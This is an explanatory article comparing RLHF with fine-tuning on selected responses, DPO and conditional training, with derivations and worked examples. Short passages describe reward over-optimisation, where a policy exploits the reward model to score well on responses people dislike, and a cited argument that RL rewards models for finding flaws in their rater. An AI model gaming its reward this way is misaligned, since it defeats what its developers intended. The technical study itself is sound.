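# Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback and Fine-Tuning on Preferred Responses: How Far They Are Equivalent

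## What are the two ways of training a model on human preferences?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training a language model to give the kinds of responses people prefer. Developers collect human judgements of the model's responses, train a second model to predict those judgements as a score, and then adjust the language model by trial and error so that its responses score higher. A simpler method, called fine-tuning on selected responses, uses the judgements as a filter. Developers keep the responses people liked and train the model to imitate them.

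Both methods can start from the same model and the same judgements, and both make well-liked responses more likely. Fine-tuning on selected responses is much easier to implement, so it matters whether RLHF produces anything the simpler method doesn't.

### Predicting the next token

A language model takes in text and gives a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the prompt and the tokens before it. The model therefore defines a probability distribution over responses $y$ to a prompt $x$. Reinforcement learning researchers call this distribution a policy and write it $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, where $\theta$ denotes the model's adjustable parameters.

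Pretraining sets those parameters by having the model predict a very large body of text. The resulting model has a lot of knowledge but makes a poor assistant. In an example from Nathan Lambert's *RLHF Book* (2026), a pretrained model might respond to a question about the capital of France with questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy, since one quiz question often follows another. *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) calls this an objective mismatch, because capturing the statistics of language is a different goal from doing what a user wants. For many things a user might want, such as a funny reply, nobody can write a formula for the goal.

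The usual first repair is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which is more next-token prediction, but on example responses of the kind the developers are after. For a prompt $x$ and an example response $y$ of $T$ tokens, training drives down this loss:

$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

A token to which the model gave a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.11 to the loss. A token at 0.01 adds about 4.6, so the biggest corrections go to the tokens to which the model gave the lowest probabilities. Developers usually leave the prompt's tokens out of the sum, so the model learns to write answers rather than questions.

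The formula has no term for quality. The model is trained to imitate every example, so all the information about what is good has to come from the choice of examples. Even here, better prediction does not always mean responses that people like more. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) ran SFT for 16 passes over their data. Judged by prediction loss on held-out examples, their models were overfitting after one pass, yet further passes kept improving people's ratings.

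### Preference data and the reward model

Preference data works in large part because telling a good answer from a bad one is much easier than writing a good one. The data mainly consists of ratings, where a labeller scores each response separately, say from 1 to 5, or comparisons, where a labeller picks the best of two or more responses to the same prompt or ranks them. Some interfaces also record how strong the preference is, but developers usually keep only the winner and the loser for training.

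The preferred response may still be wrong, because labellers compare it only with the other responses they are shown, all of which may be wrong too. Labellers also don't fully agree. Those trained by Ouyang and colleagues agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. Labellers can also rely on shortcuts. In the experiments behind OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), people picked the best of four samples. For summaries, they tended to pick sentences copied whole from the source, so the model learned to copy.

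To turn comparisons into a score, developers train a reward model, normally a language model with its output layer replaced so that it gives one number, $r(x, y)$, for a prompt and response. The link between scores and comparisons is the Bradley-Terry formula, a standard statistical model of paired contests:

$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

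Equal scores mean a 50% chance for each response. A lead of one point means 73%, and a lead of two points 88%. Only differences count, so adding ten to every score changes nothing. Fitting the reward model means choosing its parameters so that the preferences people actually expressed become as probable as possible. For a chosen response $y_c$ and a rejected response $y_r$, the loss is

$$L_{\text{RM}} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

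The rejected response counts as much as the chosen one in this loss. Bradley-Terry also assumes that a single number per response can account for all of people's choices. This is often a useful approximation, but it doesn't follow from how people judge text.

### The InstructGPT recipe

InstructGPT, the family of models that Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI built from GPT-3, set the pattern for RLHF on general instructions. About 40 contractors supplied the human data, and training ran in three stages:

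1. The contractors wrote demonstrations of good responses, and the researchers ran SFT on them. This dataset had about 13,000 prompts.
2. The contractors ranked between four and nine model responses per prompt, over 33,000 prompts, and the researchers fitted a reward model to the rankings. Nine responses yield 36 pairs.
3. The researchers trained the SFT model with reinforcement learning to score well on the reward model. This stage used 31,000 prompts and no new human labels.

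According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, shuffling all the pairs into one dataset made the reward model overfit in a single pass, because pairs from the same prompt overlap heavily. Keeping each prompt's pairs together in one batch fixed this.

The contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model's responses to plain GPT-3's in 85% of comparisons. They also preferred the PPO-trained models to the SFT models, but that is weak evidence about fine-tuning on selected responses, because the SFT models learned from demonstrations people wrote rather than model responses people picked.

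The third stage maximises an objective with two parts:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

The first part is the average score of the policy's own responses. The second is a penalty on drift away from the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which is the model training starts from (in InstructGPT, the SFT model). KL divergence measures this drift as the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the policy's responses. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty relative to the score. With $\beta$ at 0.1, a response that has become a thousand times more likely than under the reference model incurs a penalty of about 0.69 points of reward.

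The penalty is needed because the reward model only approximates human judgement. If the policy moves far enough from the starting model, it can produce responses that score highly but that people dislike, a failure known as over-optimisation. Even with the penalty, InstructGPT's scores on public language benchmarks fell somewhat, and the researchers recovered most of the loss by mixing ordinary pretraining updates into the reinforcement learning.

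The algorithm that does the maximising in this recipe is proximal policy optimisation (PPO). In words, it goes round a loop:

- The current policy writes responses to a batch of prompts, and the reward model scores them.
- The KL penalty comes off the score, token by token.
- A further network, the value function, forecasts the reward still to come at each token. The gap between what happened and the forecast is the advantage.
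- The update raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of tokens with a negative one. A clipping rule removes the incentive to push a token's probability much further than a set ratio from where it stood when the batch began.

The updated policy then generates new responses, and the loop repeats. The data are therefore on-policy, meaning they come from the current model or one very close to it.

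Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a later algorithm from DeepSeek, drops the value function. It samples a group of responses to each prompt, then calculates each response's advantage by subtracting the group's mean reward from the response's reward and dividing the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. GRPO is popular for mathematics and code, where a program called a verifier can provide the reward by checking whether an answer is correct.

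### Keeping the good responses and dropping the rest

Fine-tuning on selected responses replaces the third stage with a much simpler procedure. The model generates several responses to each prompt, and people, a reward model or a verifier pick the good ones. The developers then run SFT on those, using the loss given above.

This method uses preferences only once, to select the training examples. After that, training is ordinary prediction, with no advantage, no value function and usually no explicit KL penalty. The number of examples and the length of training limit how far the model drifts from its starting point. Drift is also limited because the examples came from the model itself or a closely related model, so they were fairly likely to begin with.

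Chaudhari and colleagues distinguish SFT, which trains a model to copy behaviour people find desirable without modelling what makes it desirable, from RLHF, in which developers try to infer the goal behind people's judgements and then optimise the model for it. The distinction is useful but somewhat less sharp for fine-tuning on selected responses. If a reward model selects the responses, this method also uses an inferred goal, though only through the choice of examples.

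### One prompt, four responses

Suppose the prompt is "Why is the sky blue?" and the model writes four responses:

- A explains briefly and correctly that air scatters blue light more than red.
- B gives the same explanation but rambles.
- C claims that the sky reflects the ocean.
- D changes the subject.

Suppose a labeller ranks four responses, A, B, C and D, from best to worst, which makes six pairs. Suppose also that the reward model, after training on many such rankings, scores them 2, 1, −1 and −2. The Bradley-Terry formula then gives a 73% probability that A is preferred to B and a 95% probability that A is preferred to C.

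Fine-tuning on the single best response uses only A. Training raises the probability of A's tokens, and B, C and D never appear in the loss. They do become less likely in one sense, because probabilities sum to one and A's gain must come from other responses. But the loss doesn't distinguish them from anything else the model might have written. Training therefore treats B, a decent answer, the same as D.

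Training on A can make C more or less likely. Suppose A and C both open with "The sky looks blue because". Training on A makes that opening more likely, which raises C's probability. It also makes A's next word more likely where the two responses first differ, which lowers C's probability. The net change depends on which effect is larger.

GRPO can also be applied to the same four responses. On the first update, the KL penalty is zero because the policy still equals the reference model. The mean score is 0 and the standard deviation is about 1.58, which gives the following advantages.

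| Response | Reward score | Weight in fine-tuning on the best response | Weight in a first GRPO update |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, brief and correct | 2 | 1 | +1.26 |
| B, correct but rambling | 1 | 0 | +0.63 |
| C, the ocean myth | −1 | 0 | −0.63 |
| D, off the subject | −2 | 0 | −1.26 |

In both columns, the weight multiplies the same quantity, the direction in parameter space that makes a response more likely. A negative weight makes the response less likely, so GRPO directly lowers the probability of C and D. Where A and C share an opening, their updates partly cancel. At the first word where they differ, the update makes A's word more likely and C's less likely. B's reward is above average, so GRPO makes B somewhat more likely. PPO would instead compare B's reward with the value function's forecast. If that forecast were 1.5, B's reward would fall below it, and PPO would make B less likely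 too.

In RLHF, the policy also generates new responses after the update, so if the ocean myth reappears in different words, the reward model can give it a low score again. A single round of selection and SFT doesn't check the updated model's responses, though developers can do this by repeating the round.

Fine-tuning on preferred responses can still make use of the rejected ones. If a reward model selected the preferred response, it learned what to select partly from the rejected responses or similar ones. But this method never trains the policy itself to avoid them.

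### Direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) sits between the two methods, and people often file it with the wrong one. It has no reinforcement learning loop and no separate reward model. As *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) puts it, DPO trains on preferences in a "supervised learning-like fashion". The data are a fixed set of pairs, and the loss for each pair is

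$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(s_\theta(x,y_c) - s_\theta(x,y_r)\big), \qquad s_\theta(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

This is the reward model's loss from earlier, with $s_\theta$ replacing the score from a separate network. The value of $s_\theta$ is positive for a response that the policy has made more likely than it was under the reference model, and negative for one that it has made less likely. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced the method, justifies the substitution with a formula for the policy that best satisfies the KL-penalised objective. DPO therefore aims at the same objective as RLHF, and the reference model inside the loss serves the same purpose as the KL penalty, as *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) notes.

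On the pair A and C, DPO pushes A's probability up and C's down, whereas SFT on preferred responses does not push against C. The DPO loss depends only on the ratio between the two probabilities, so doubling A's while halving C's gives the same loss as halving A's while cutting C's to an eighth. In practice, the probabilities of both responses often fall, with the rejected one's falling further. SFT on A is unlikely to have this effect because it directly trains the model to make A more probable.

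DPO trains on the rejected responses as well as the preferred ones, so an experiment in which DPO matches PPO doesn't show that imitating the preferred responses alone would match PPO too.

### What "equally effective" can mean

A claim that two training methods work equally well could mean at least four different things, and it can be true of a pair of models in one sense but not in another.

The easiest kind of equivalence to measure is equal reward score. Both models answer the same prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and the averages match. But RLHF maximises this same score, and past some point a higher score goes with worse responses. Two models with equal scores could therefore differ in quality, and the model with the higher score could be the worse one.

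Equal human win rate is closer to what developers care about. A win rate is the share of comparisons in which judges prefer a model's response to a baseline's, so it depends on the judges, the prompts and the baseline. If two models each beat the same baseline 60% of the time, Bradley-Terry implies that each would win half of their direct comparisons, but real preferences may not follow this pattern. Small samples add further uncertainty. InstructGPT's 85% win rate against GPT-3, for example, had a margin of error of three percentage points either way.

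Another test of equivalence is whether the two methods reach equal quality at the same drift from the reference model. Researchers often measure this drift as KL divergence and compare the quality each method achieves at a given divergence. If two models have the same win rate but one has moved ten times as far from the reference model, that one has had more opportunity to lose other skills or pick up the reward model's quirks. Comparing a heavily trained PPO model with a lightly trained SFT model doesn't show whether a difference comes from the method or the amount of training.

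The last kind of equivalence is equal quality for the same amount of computing. Ouyang and colleagues report that SFT of their largest model took 4.9 petaflop/s-days (one such unit is a day's work at $10^{15}$ operations per second). Reinforcement learning took 60, about twelve times as much, and pretraining GPT-3 took 3,640. The SFT figure is for training on demonstrations. Fine-tuning on selected responses also requires computing to generate and score the candidates, most of which it then discards, so the gap is probably smaller than twelvefold. Two methods could also perform equally well with a small amount of computing but differ with a large amount, if only one of them keeps improving with more computing.

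## How does fine-tuning on selected responses work?

In the example about the blue sky, fine-tuning kept one response out of four. A real training run applies the same idea to thousands of prompts:

1. Choose the prompts. Developers often reuse those from the earlier SFT stage, although this can cause some overfitting.
2. Sample $n$ responses to each prompt.
3. Score every response.
4. Select the responses to keep.
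5. Run SFT on the selected responses.
6. Stop, or go back to step 2 with the newly trained model writing the responses.

In pseudocode:

```
model ← starting model
sampler ← starting model
for each round:
    pool ← empty
    for each prompt x:
        repeat n times:
            y ← response to x from sampler
            add (x, y, score(x, y)) to pool
    chosen ← select(pool)
    model ← SFT(model, chosen)
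    sampler ← model
```

One pass through the outer loop is called rejection-sampling fine-tuning, after the statistical method of drawing from a simple distribution and discarding the draws that fail a test. Several passes are called expert iteration, a name from game-playing programs in which a neural network learns to imitate a slow search that finds better moves than the network does alone. In fine-tuning, sampling many responses and picking the best replaces the slow search.

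Lambert notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the method has no standard implementation, so two papers that use the same name for it may differ in any of the choices below. As a control, Lambert suggests training a second copy of the model on responses picked at random from the same pool. If the model trained on selected responses does no better than this copy, the scores carried no useful information, and any improvement came from something else, such as extra training on the format.

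### Who judges the responses

FeedME, which OpenAI used for some of its early instruction-following models, runs SFT on human demonstrations and on model samples that labellers gave the top rating. Human selection avoids the errors of a reward model, but it is expensive. With 16 responses to each of 10,000 prompts, people would have to read 160,000 responses each round.

A reward model can score that many responses easily, but it makes more mistakes. *RAFT* (reward-ranked fine-tuning; Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) used a reward model that agreed with the human choice in about 75% of held-out comparisons. Picking the highest-scoring response out of many also favours responses that the reward model overrates.

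A verifier is more reliable, but it works only for tasks with answers a program can check. It usually checks only the final answer, so it accepts bad reasoning that happens to reach the right one. This matters most when the answer is easy to guess. *STaR* (2022), which introduced a method for training models to reason, reports that many poor explanations pass the check on tasks such as yes-or-no questions.

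### Whose responses the model learns from

A model that learns only from its own responses must already produce some good ones before selection can make them more common. *STaR* reports that GPT-2 could not improve this way even on arithmetic, because it solved too few problems at the start.

STaR (the Self-Taught Reasoner) partly remedies the lack of training examples for problems the model can't yet solve. The model works through each problem step by step, and the developers keep the solutions that reach the right answer. For each problem the model got wrong, they show it the correct answer as a hint and ask for reasoning that leads there. They then run SFT on both kinds of solution, with the hints removed, and repeat the cycle. However, the reasoning the model writes when it already knows the answer may not be reasoning that would have led it there without the hint. *EpiCaR* (2026), which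 uses STaR as a baseline, describes it as often greatly worsening calibration, meaning how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy.

Generating new responses in every round takes time, so some methods reuse old ones. In ReST (reinforced self-training), the model writes a large set of responses in a Grow step, then is trained on the better ones in an Improve step. One Grow step can supply several Improve steps (*Exploring Advanced Large Language Models with LLMsuite*, 2024). But the reused responses come from an older version of the model, so they don't include anything new that the current version has learned to write.

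Developers can also take the responses from a stronger model. These may include solutions that the trained model would never find by itself. But any improvement then comes partly from copying the stronger model, so experiments that use such responses are weak evidence about how selection compares with reinforcement learning.

### Which responses to keep

With a reward model, the simplest rule is to keep the highest-scoring response to each prompt. Developers can instead pool the responses to all the prompts and keep the highest-scoring ones overall. In an example from Lambert, each rule keeps five responses out of twenty.

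| Prompt | Scores of the four responses | Kept by "best per prompt" | Kept by "best five overall" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7, 0.3, 0.5, 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 0.4, 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.9, 0.3, 0.4, 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.9 and 0.7 |
| 4 | 0.2, 0.5, 0.8, 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.6 | 0.6 | none |

Choosing the best five responses overall gives a slightly higher average score (0.78 against 0.76), but it drops prompt 5, where the model most needs to improve. It also relies on comparing scores between prompts, which reward-model training doesn't make meaningful. The Bradley-Terry loss depends only on score differences within a prompt, so adding ten to every score for prompt 3 would leave the loss unchanged but put all four of that prompt's responses in the top five. Dong and colleagues treat each prompt separately partly for this reason.

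Keeping the best response per prompt has a different weakness, which is that it keeps a response even when all of them are bad. Requiring a minimum score would prevent this.

Selection by rank also ignores the scale of the scores. Multiplying every reward by ten changes nothing about which response comes top, whereas in RLHF it would make the KL penalty ten times weaker relative to the reward. Developers who want a KL penalty in RAFT can put it into the ranking, by ordering responses according to

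$$r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

A verifier typically gives only a pass or a fail, so there is no single best response. Developers can keep every correct solution or set a maximum per problem. Without a maximum, easy problems dominate the training data. A problem the model solves 90% of the time supplies nine times as many examples as one it solves 10% of the time.

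### How many samples, how varied and how many rounds

A larger $n$ raises the chance that at least one response is good. If the model solves a problem 10% of the time, four samples include at least one correct solution 34% of the time, and 16 samples do so 81% of the time. When a reward model scores the responses, the gains shrink as $n$ grows. If scores follow a normal distribution, the best of four responses is on average about 1.0 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 16 about 1.8, and the best of 64 about 2.3.

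Extra samples help only if they differ from one another, which depends on the sampling temperature. Sampling at temperature $\lambda$ raises each token's probability to the power $1/\lambda$ and then rescales the results to sum to one. If one token is four times as likely as another at temperature 1, it is twice as likely at temperature 2 and 16 times as likely at temperature 0.5. At temperatures near zero, all $n$ responses are almost identical, so picking the best one makes little difference, and at very high temperatures the responses become nonsense.

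Repeating the process lets each round select from better responses than the last. Suppose one round raises the success rate on a hard problem from 1% to 10%. In the next round, 16 samples will include at least one correct solution 81% of the time, up from 15%.

More rounds also move the model further from where it started. Dong and colleagues continue until the reward levels off. Their basic objective has no KL penalty, and the policy that maximises it would always give the highest-scoring response to each prompt. In practice, stopping early keeps the model from reaching that policy. The gains are also limited. *Beyond Human Data* (2023), which introduced the ReST-EM variant, notes that the trained model's success rate on one attempt may still be lower than its success rate over many attempts.

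### The named variants

Most published methods differ only in these choices. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) groups STaR, ReST-EM and RFT as one approach, in which a model generates reasoning, a check on the answer filters it, and SFT trains the model on the reasoning that passes.

| Method | Judge | Whose responses | What sets it apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| FeedME | Human labellers | OpenAI's models | Adds human demonstrations |
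| RAFT | Reward model | The current model | Keeps the best of $n$ per prompt, with new samples each round |
| RFT | Verifier | The starting model | Usually a single round |
| STaR | Verifier | The current model, with hints where it failed | Trains on reasoning written backwards from the answer |
| ReST | Reward model | The model at the last Grow step | Reuses one set of samples for several rounds of training |
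| ReST-EM | Verifier or other reward function | The current model | Derives the loop from expectation-maximisation |
| Expert iteration | Any | The current model | General name for the repeated version |
| Quark | Reward function | The current model | Keeps every response and labels it by quality |

Expectation-maximisation is a statistical method that alternates between estimating hidden variables and refitting a model to those estimates. In ReST-EM, sampling and scoring responses is the estimation step, and supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the refitting step.

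Papers do not always use the names of these methods consistently. RFT usually means rejection-sampling fine-tuning on correct solutions, but *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) cites RAFT as its source for RFT.

### Conditional training

Apart from Quark, all these methods throw away most of the model's responses, while conditional training keeps them. Developers label each response by quality, for example as "good" or "bad", and put the label in front of the response. SFT then trains the model to predict good responses after "good" and bad responses after "bad". When people use the model, the developers always supply the "good" label.

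In the sky example, A and B would get the "good" label, and C and D the "bad" one. Suppose the model originally writes the four responses with probabilities 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. If training on labelled samples works perfectly, the model's distribution after the "good" label is

$$\pi(y \mid x, \text{good}) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, P(\text{good} \mid x, y)}{\sum_{y'} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y' \mid x)\, P(\text{good} \mid x, y')}$$

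This gives A a probability of one third and B two thirds. If the developers instead delete the bad samples and run ordinary SFT on the good ones, A and B still appear in a ratio of one to two, so the target is the same. With unlimited data and perfect training, the model would behave the same whether the developers labelled the bad responses or discarded them. Any advantage of labelling has to come from what the model learns from the bad responses during training. They can still teach it grammar and facts, and their contrast with the good ones can help it learn what makes a response good.

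Luo and colleagues show that this distribution maximises the kind of KL-penalised reward used in RLHF, where the reward is the logarithm of the probability that the response earns positive feedback.

*Quark* (Lu, Welleck and colleagues, 2022) combines labels with expert iteration. In each round, the current model is given the label for the highest-reward group and writes new responses, which join a growing pool. Quark sorts the pool by reward, divides it into equal groups (five in the experiments on reducing toxic text), and gives each group its own label. It then trains the model on all the groups, with a KL penalty.

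In tests of these design choices, 3.5% of prompts led to at least one toxic continuation in 25 under the full method. That share was 18.3% when the samples came from the starting model instead of the current one, which supports sampling afresh. Training on only the top fifth of responses, with their label kept, lowered the share to 1.4% but made the text much less fluent and less varied. The same training without labels gave 14.6%, worse than the full method. The labels seem to have helped with fluency, but it is unclear from these tests whether they reduce toxicity more than plain selection does.

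### Labels during pretraining

Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, used labels from the start of training. They trained small models, with 124 million parameters, on 3.32 billion tokens. The three tasks were to avoid toxic text, to avoid revealing personal information, and to write Python code that follows a standard style guide. Despite the paper's title, automatic scorers replaced human judges in all three. They labelled each sentence or line of code separately, which worked much better than labelling whole documents.

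A toxicity classifier gave text from the normally trained model an average score of 0.0141. Text from the conditionally trained model scored 0.0011, about 13 times lower, and the score was still falling when training ended. In another test, a language model spent ten rounds writing prompts designed to bring out bad text. The conditionally trained model usually scored much better than the normal one, but its scores kept getting worse from round to round.

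Of the alternatives Korbak and colleagues tried, filtering is the closest to fine-tuning on selected responses. It discards low-scoring documents and makes several passes over the rest. Filtering was always the best or second-best at avoiding unwanted text. However, on the personal information and Python style tasks, it reduced general ability the most, which the researchers estimated by how far a model's predictions were from GPT-3's. Conditional training had the best overall trade-off, although filtering did better on a set of programming problems.

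This fits the idea that models can still learn something useful from bad text. But filtering also scored whole documents, while conditional training scored single sentences or lines, so some of conditional training's advantage may come from the finer scoring.

Introducing the labels earlier also helped. The model's text contained 0.0013 pieces of personal information per character with labels throughout pretraining, 0.0018 when normal training came first and labels were used only for the second half, and 0.0023 when they were used only for the last tenth. The models that started earlier also saw more labelled text, so these results don't separate the effect of timing from that of quantity.

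Korbak and colleagues also tried fine-tuning a normally pretrained model using reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, but they left out the results because they couldn't get this method to compete with supervised fine-tuning. Their study therefore shows that labelling during pretraining worked better than labelling afterwards, but not that it works better than a well-run RLHF pipeline.

### What has followed

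In the later paper *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) trained larger models, with 1.7 billion parameters, and inserted a warning tag into unsafe web text. During generation, a search procedure dropped the candidate continuations most likely to lead to the tag. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on harmless maths problems, which often weakens safety training, and measured how often harmful requests succeeded.

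The rate was 38.8% for a model pretrained on ordinary web data and 43.8% for one pretrained only on the safest text, so discarding unsafe text raised the rate. Adding rewritten versions of unsafe text, examples of refusals, and moral lessons lowered it to 20.0%. The full recipe, with tags and the search procedure, lowered it to about 8%. The rate was about 30% for a normally pretrained model that met the tags only during fine-tuning, but that model probably also lacked the rewritten text and the other additions, so the timing of the tags may not explain the whole gap.

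In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) varied when the same set of measures began. The tag-guided search worked best when the tags were present from the start. With ordinary sampling, models were often safest when the measures began 20% to 60% of the way through pretraining.

Labels can also improve a model's abilities. Cui, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective X Training*, had a language model grade training documents for qualities such as expertise and accuracy, and put each grade before the text. For a model with 7.5 billion parameters trained from scratch, this raised the average benchmark score from 43.1 to 48.7. When they continued training an existing model, using labels achieved the same performance with up to 2.8 times less computing, including the computing used for grading. During SFT the gains were only 0.8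 to 1.7 points. The researchers think this is because SFT data has already been heavily selected, which leaves smaller differences in quality for the labels to mark.

A label at the start of a text can lose its influence as the text goes on, because the model also infers from the text what kind of writing should come next. Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, addressed this by replacing the two labels with 844 features of the upcoming text, which reach the model through a separate channel that the text can't alter. When an automated attacker added wording to the prompts to cancel the steering, their 3-billion-parameter model kept 92% of its steering strength, while two other open models, steered by ordinary prompts, kept 26% and 19%. The new model did slightly worse on most benchmarks than a similar model without the channel. Labelling in this much detail would also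 take about half as much computing as the pretraining run, for a dataset that the model reads only once.

Some advocates think labels should replace reinforcement learning for alignment altogether. The forum post *The Best Way to Align an LLM* argues that reinforcement learning rewards a model for finding flaws in its rater, while pretraining on labelled examples does not, and suggests that this may largely solve the problem of giving a model its intended goals. Its main evidence comes from experiments by Korbak and colleagues and by Maini and colleagues, but these compare labelling with supervised fine-tuning and other ways of choosing data, so they can't show that labelling is better than RLHF.

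Luo and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with a form of conditional training that uses written feedback instead of labels. A comment might say, for example, that an answer is correct but too long. They trained the model to produce, given each comment, the response that had received it. In later rounds, they gave the model positive comments, had it write new responses, and collected feedback on those. In pilot experiments, this method matched or beat both rejection-sampling fine-tuning and GRPO. Written feedback carries more information than a score, but *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that models trained on it may learn to follow critiques even when the critiques are wrong.

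## Why might the two methods produce similar models?

Both methods start from the reference model's distribution over responses and shift probability towards the responses that score well. For each method, a formula gives the distribution that perfect training would reach. The formulas differ, but the distributions they give are often close, and in one important case they are almost the same.

### The best policy under a KL penalty

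Take a single prompt and leave it out of the notation. RLHF maximises the average reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the reference model:

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\left[r(y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right]$$

Now build a new distribution by multiplying each reference probability by $e^{r(y)/\beta}$ and dividing by the total, $Z$, so that the results sum to one:

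$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives $r(y) = \beta \log \big(\pi^*(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\big) + \beta \log Z$. Putting this into the objective makes $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ cancel:

$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The first term is the same for every policy. KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best policy is $\pi^*$. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives this proof and notes that statisticians use the same argument to justify variational inference, a way of approximating distributions that are hard to compute. DPO uses the same rearrangement to replace the reward with a ratio of probabilities.

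If one response scores a point higher than another, the ratio of its probability to the other's rises by a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$. This factor is about 2.7 when $\beta$ is 1 and about 22,000 when $\beta$ is 0.1.

In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) interpret the formula as a Bayesian update. The reference model is the prior, the factor $e^{r(y)/\beta}$ is the evidence, and $\pi^*$ is the posterior. Without the KL penalty, the best policy would always give the single highest-scoring response, even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. On this reading, the penalty is therefore more than a precaution against a faulty reward model.

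They also separate choosing a target distribution from getting a model to approximate it, two problems that RLHF combines. Reinforcement learning is one way to solve the second problem. Another is to sample from the reference model and discard unacceptable responses, which is how fine-tuning on selected responses begins. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), which bases safety arguments on the Bayesian interpretation, adds that stopping reinforcement learning at a chosen KL divergence often has much the same effect as an explicit penalty. So the lack of a penalty term in most fine-tuning on selected responses may matter less than it seems.

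### The distribution of the best of n

In best-of-n sampling, the reference model writes $n$ responses and the highest-scoring one is the output. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, derive the distribution this produces. Let $F(y)$ be the probability that one sample scores no higher than $y$, and $F^-(y)$ the probability that it scores strictly lower. The best of $n$ scores no higher than $y$ only if all $n$ samples do, which has probability $F(y)^n$. Subtracting the probability that all of them score strictly lower leaves the probability that the best one is $y$ itself (assuming that no two different responses have the same score):

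$$\pi^{(n)}(y) = F(y)^n - F^-(y)^n$$

Long responses are individually very improbable, so $F$ behaves almost like a continuous percentile $u$, spread evenly between 0 and 1 under the reference model. The percentile of the best of $n$ then has density $n u^{n-1}$. Averaging the logarithm of this density gives the KL divergence from the reference model, and averaging $u$ gives the win rate against it:

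$$D_{\text{KL}} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}, \qquad \text{win rate} = \frac{n}{n+1}$$

The win rate also follows from counting samples. Best-of-n picks the best of $n$ samples from the reference model, and this pick is compared with one more sample from the same model. Each of the $n+1$ samples is equally likely to be the best, so best-of-n wins with probability $n/(n+1)$.

| $n$ | KL divergence | Win rate over the reference model |
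|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 80% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 94% |

The 94% win rate is measured with the same score that was used to pick the responses, so it does not predict what people would prefer.

Beirami and colleagues prove that the KL formula, which researchers had long treated as exact, is only an upper bound, as is the formula for the win rate. If a model has just two equally likely outputs, the KL divergence never exceeds $\log 2$, about 0.69, however large $n$ is, and the win rate never exceeds 75%, because the two responses being compared are often the same. The KL formula is similarly loose for prompts such as "What is the capital of France?", where a few responses have most of the probability. Studies that plotted quality against this formula have therefore, if anything, made best-of-n look slightly worse than it is.

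### A worked example

Suppose a prompt has only four possible responses, with the reference probabilities and rewards below, and $\beta$ is 1. Multiplying the reference probabilities by $e^0$, $e^1$, $e^2$ and $e^3$ gives 0.400, 0.815, 1.478 and 2.009, and dividing these by their sum, 4.702, gives the RLHF optimum. For best-of-4, the cumulative probabilities are 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1. Their fourth powers are 0.026, 0.240, 0.656 and 1, and the differences between successive values give the last column.

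| Response | Reward | Reference model | RLHF optimum | Best-of-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.085 | 0.026 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.173 | 0.215 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.314 | 0.416 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.1 | 0.427 | 0.344 |
| **Mean reward** | | 1.00 | 2.08 | 2.08 |
| **KL divergence** | | 0 | 0.54 | 0.59 |

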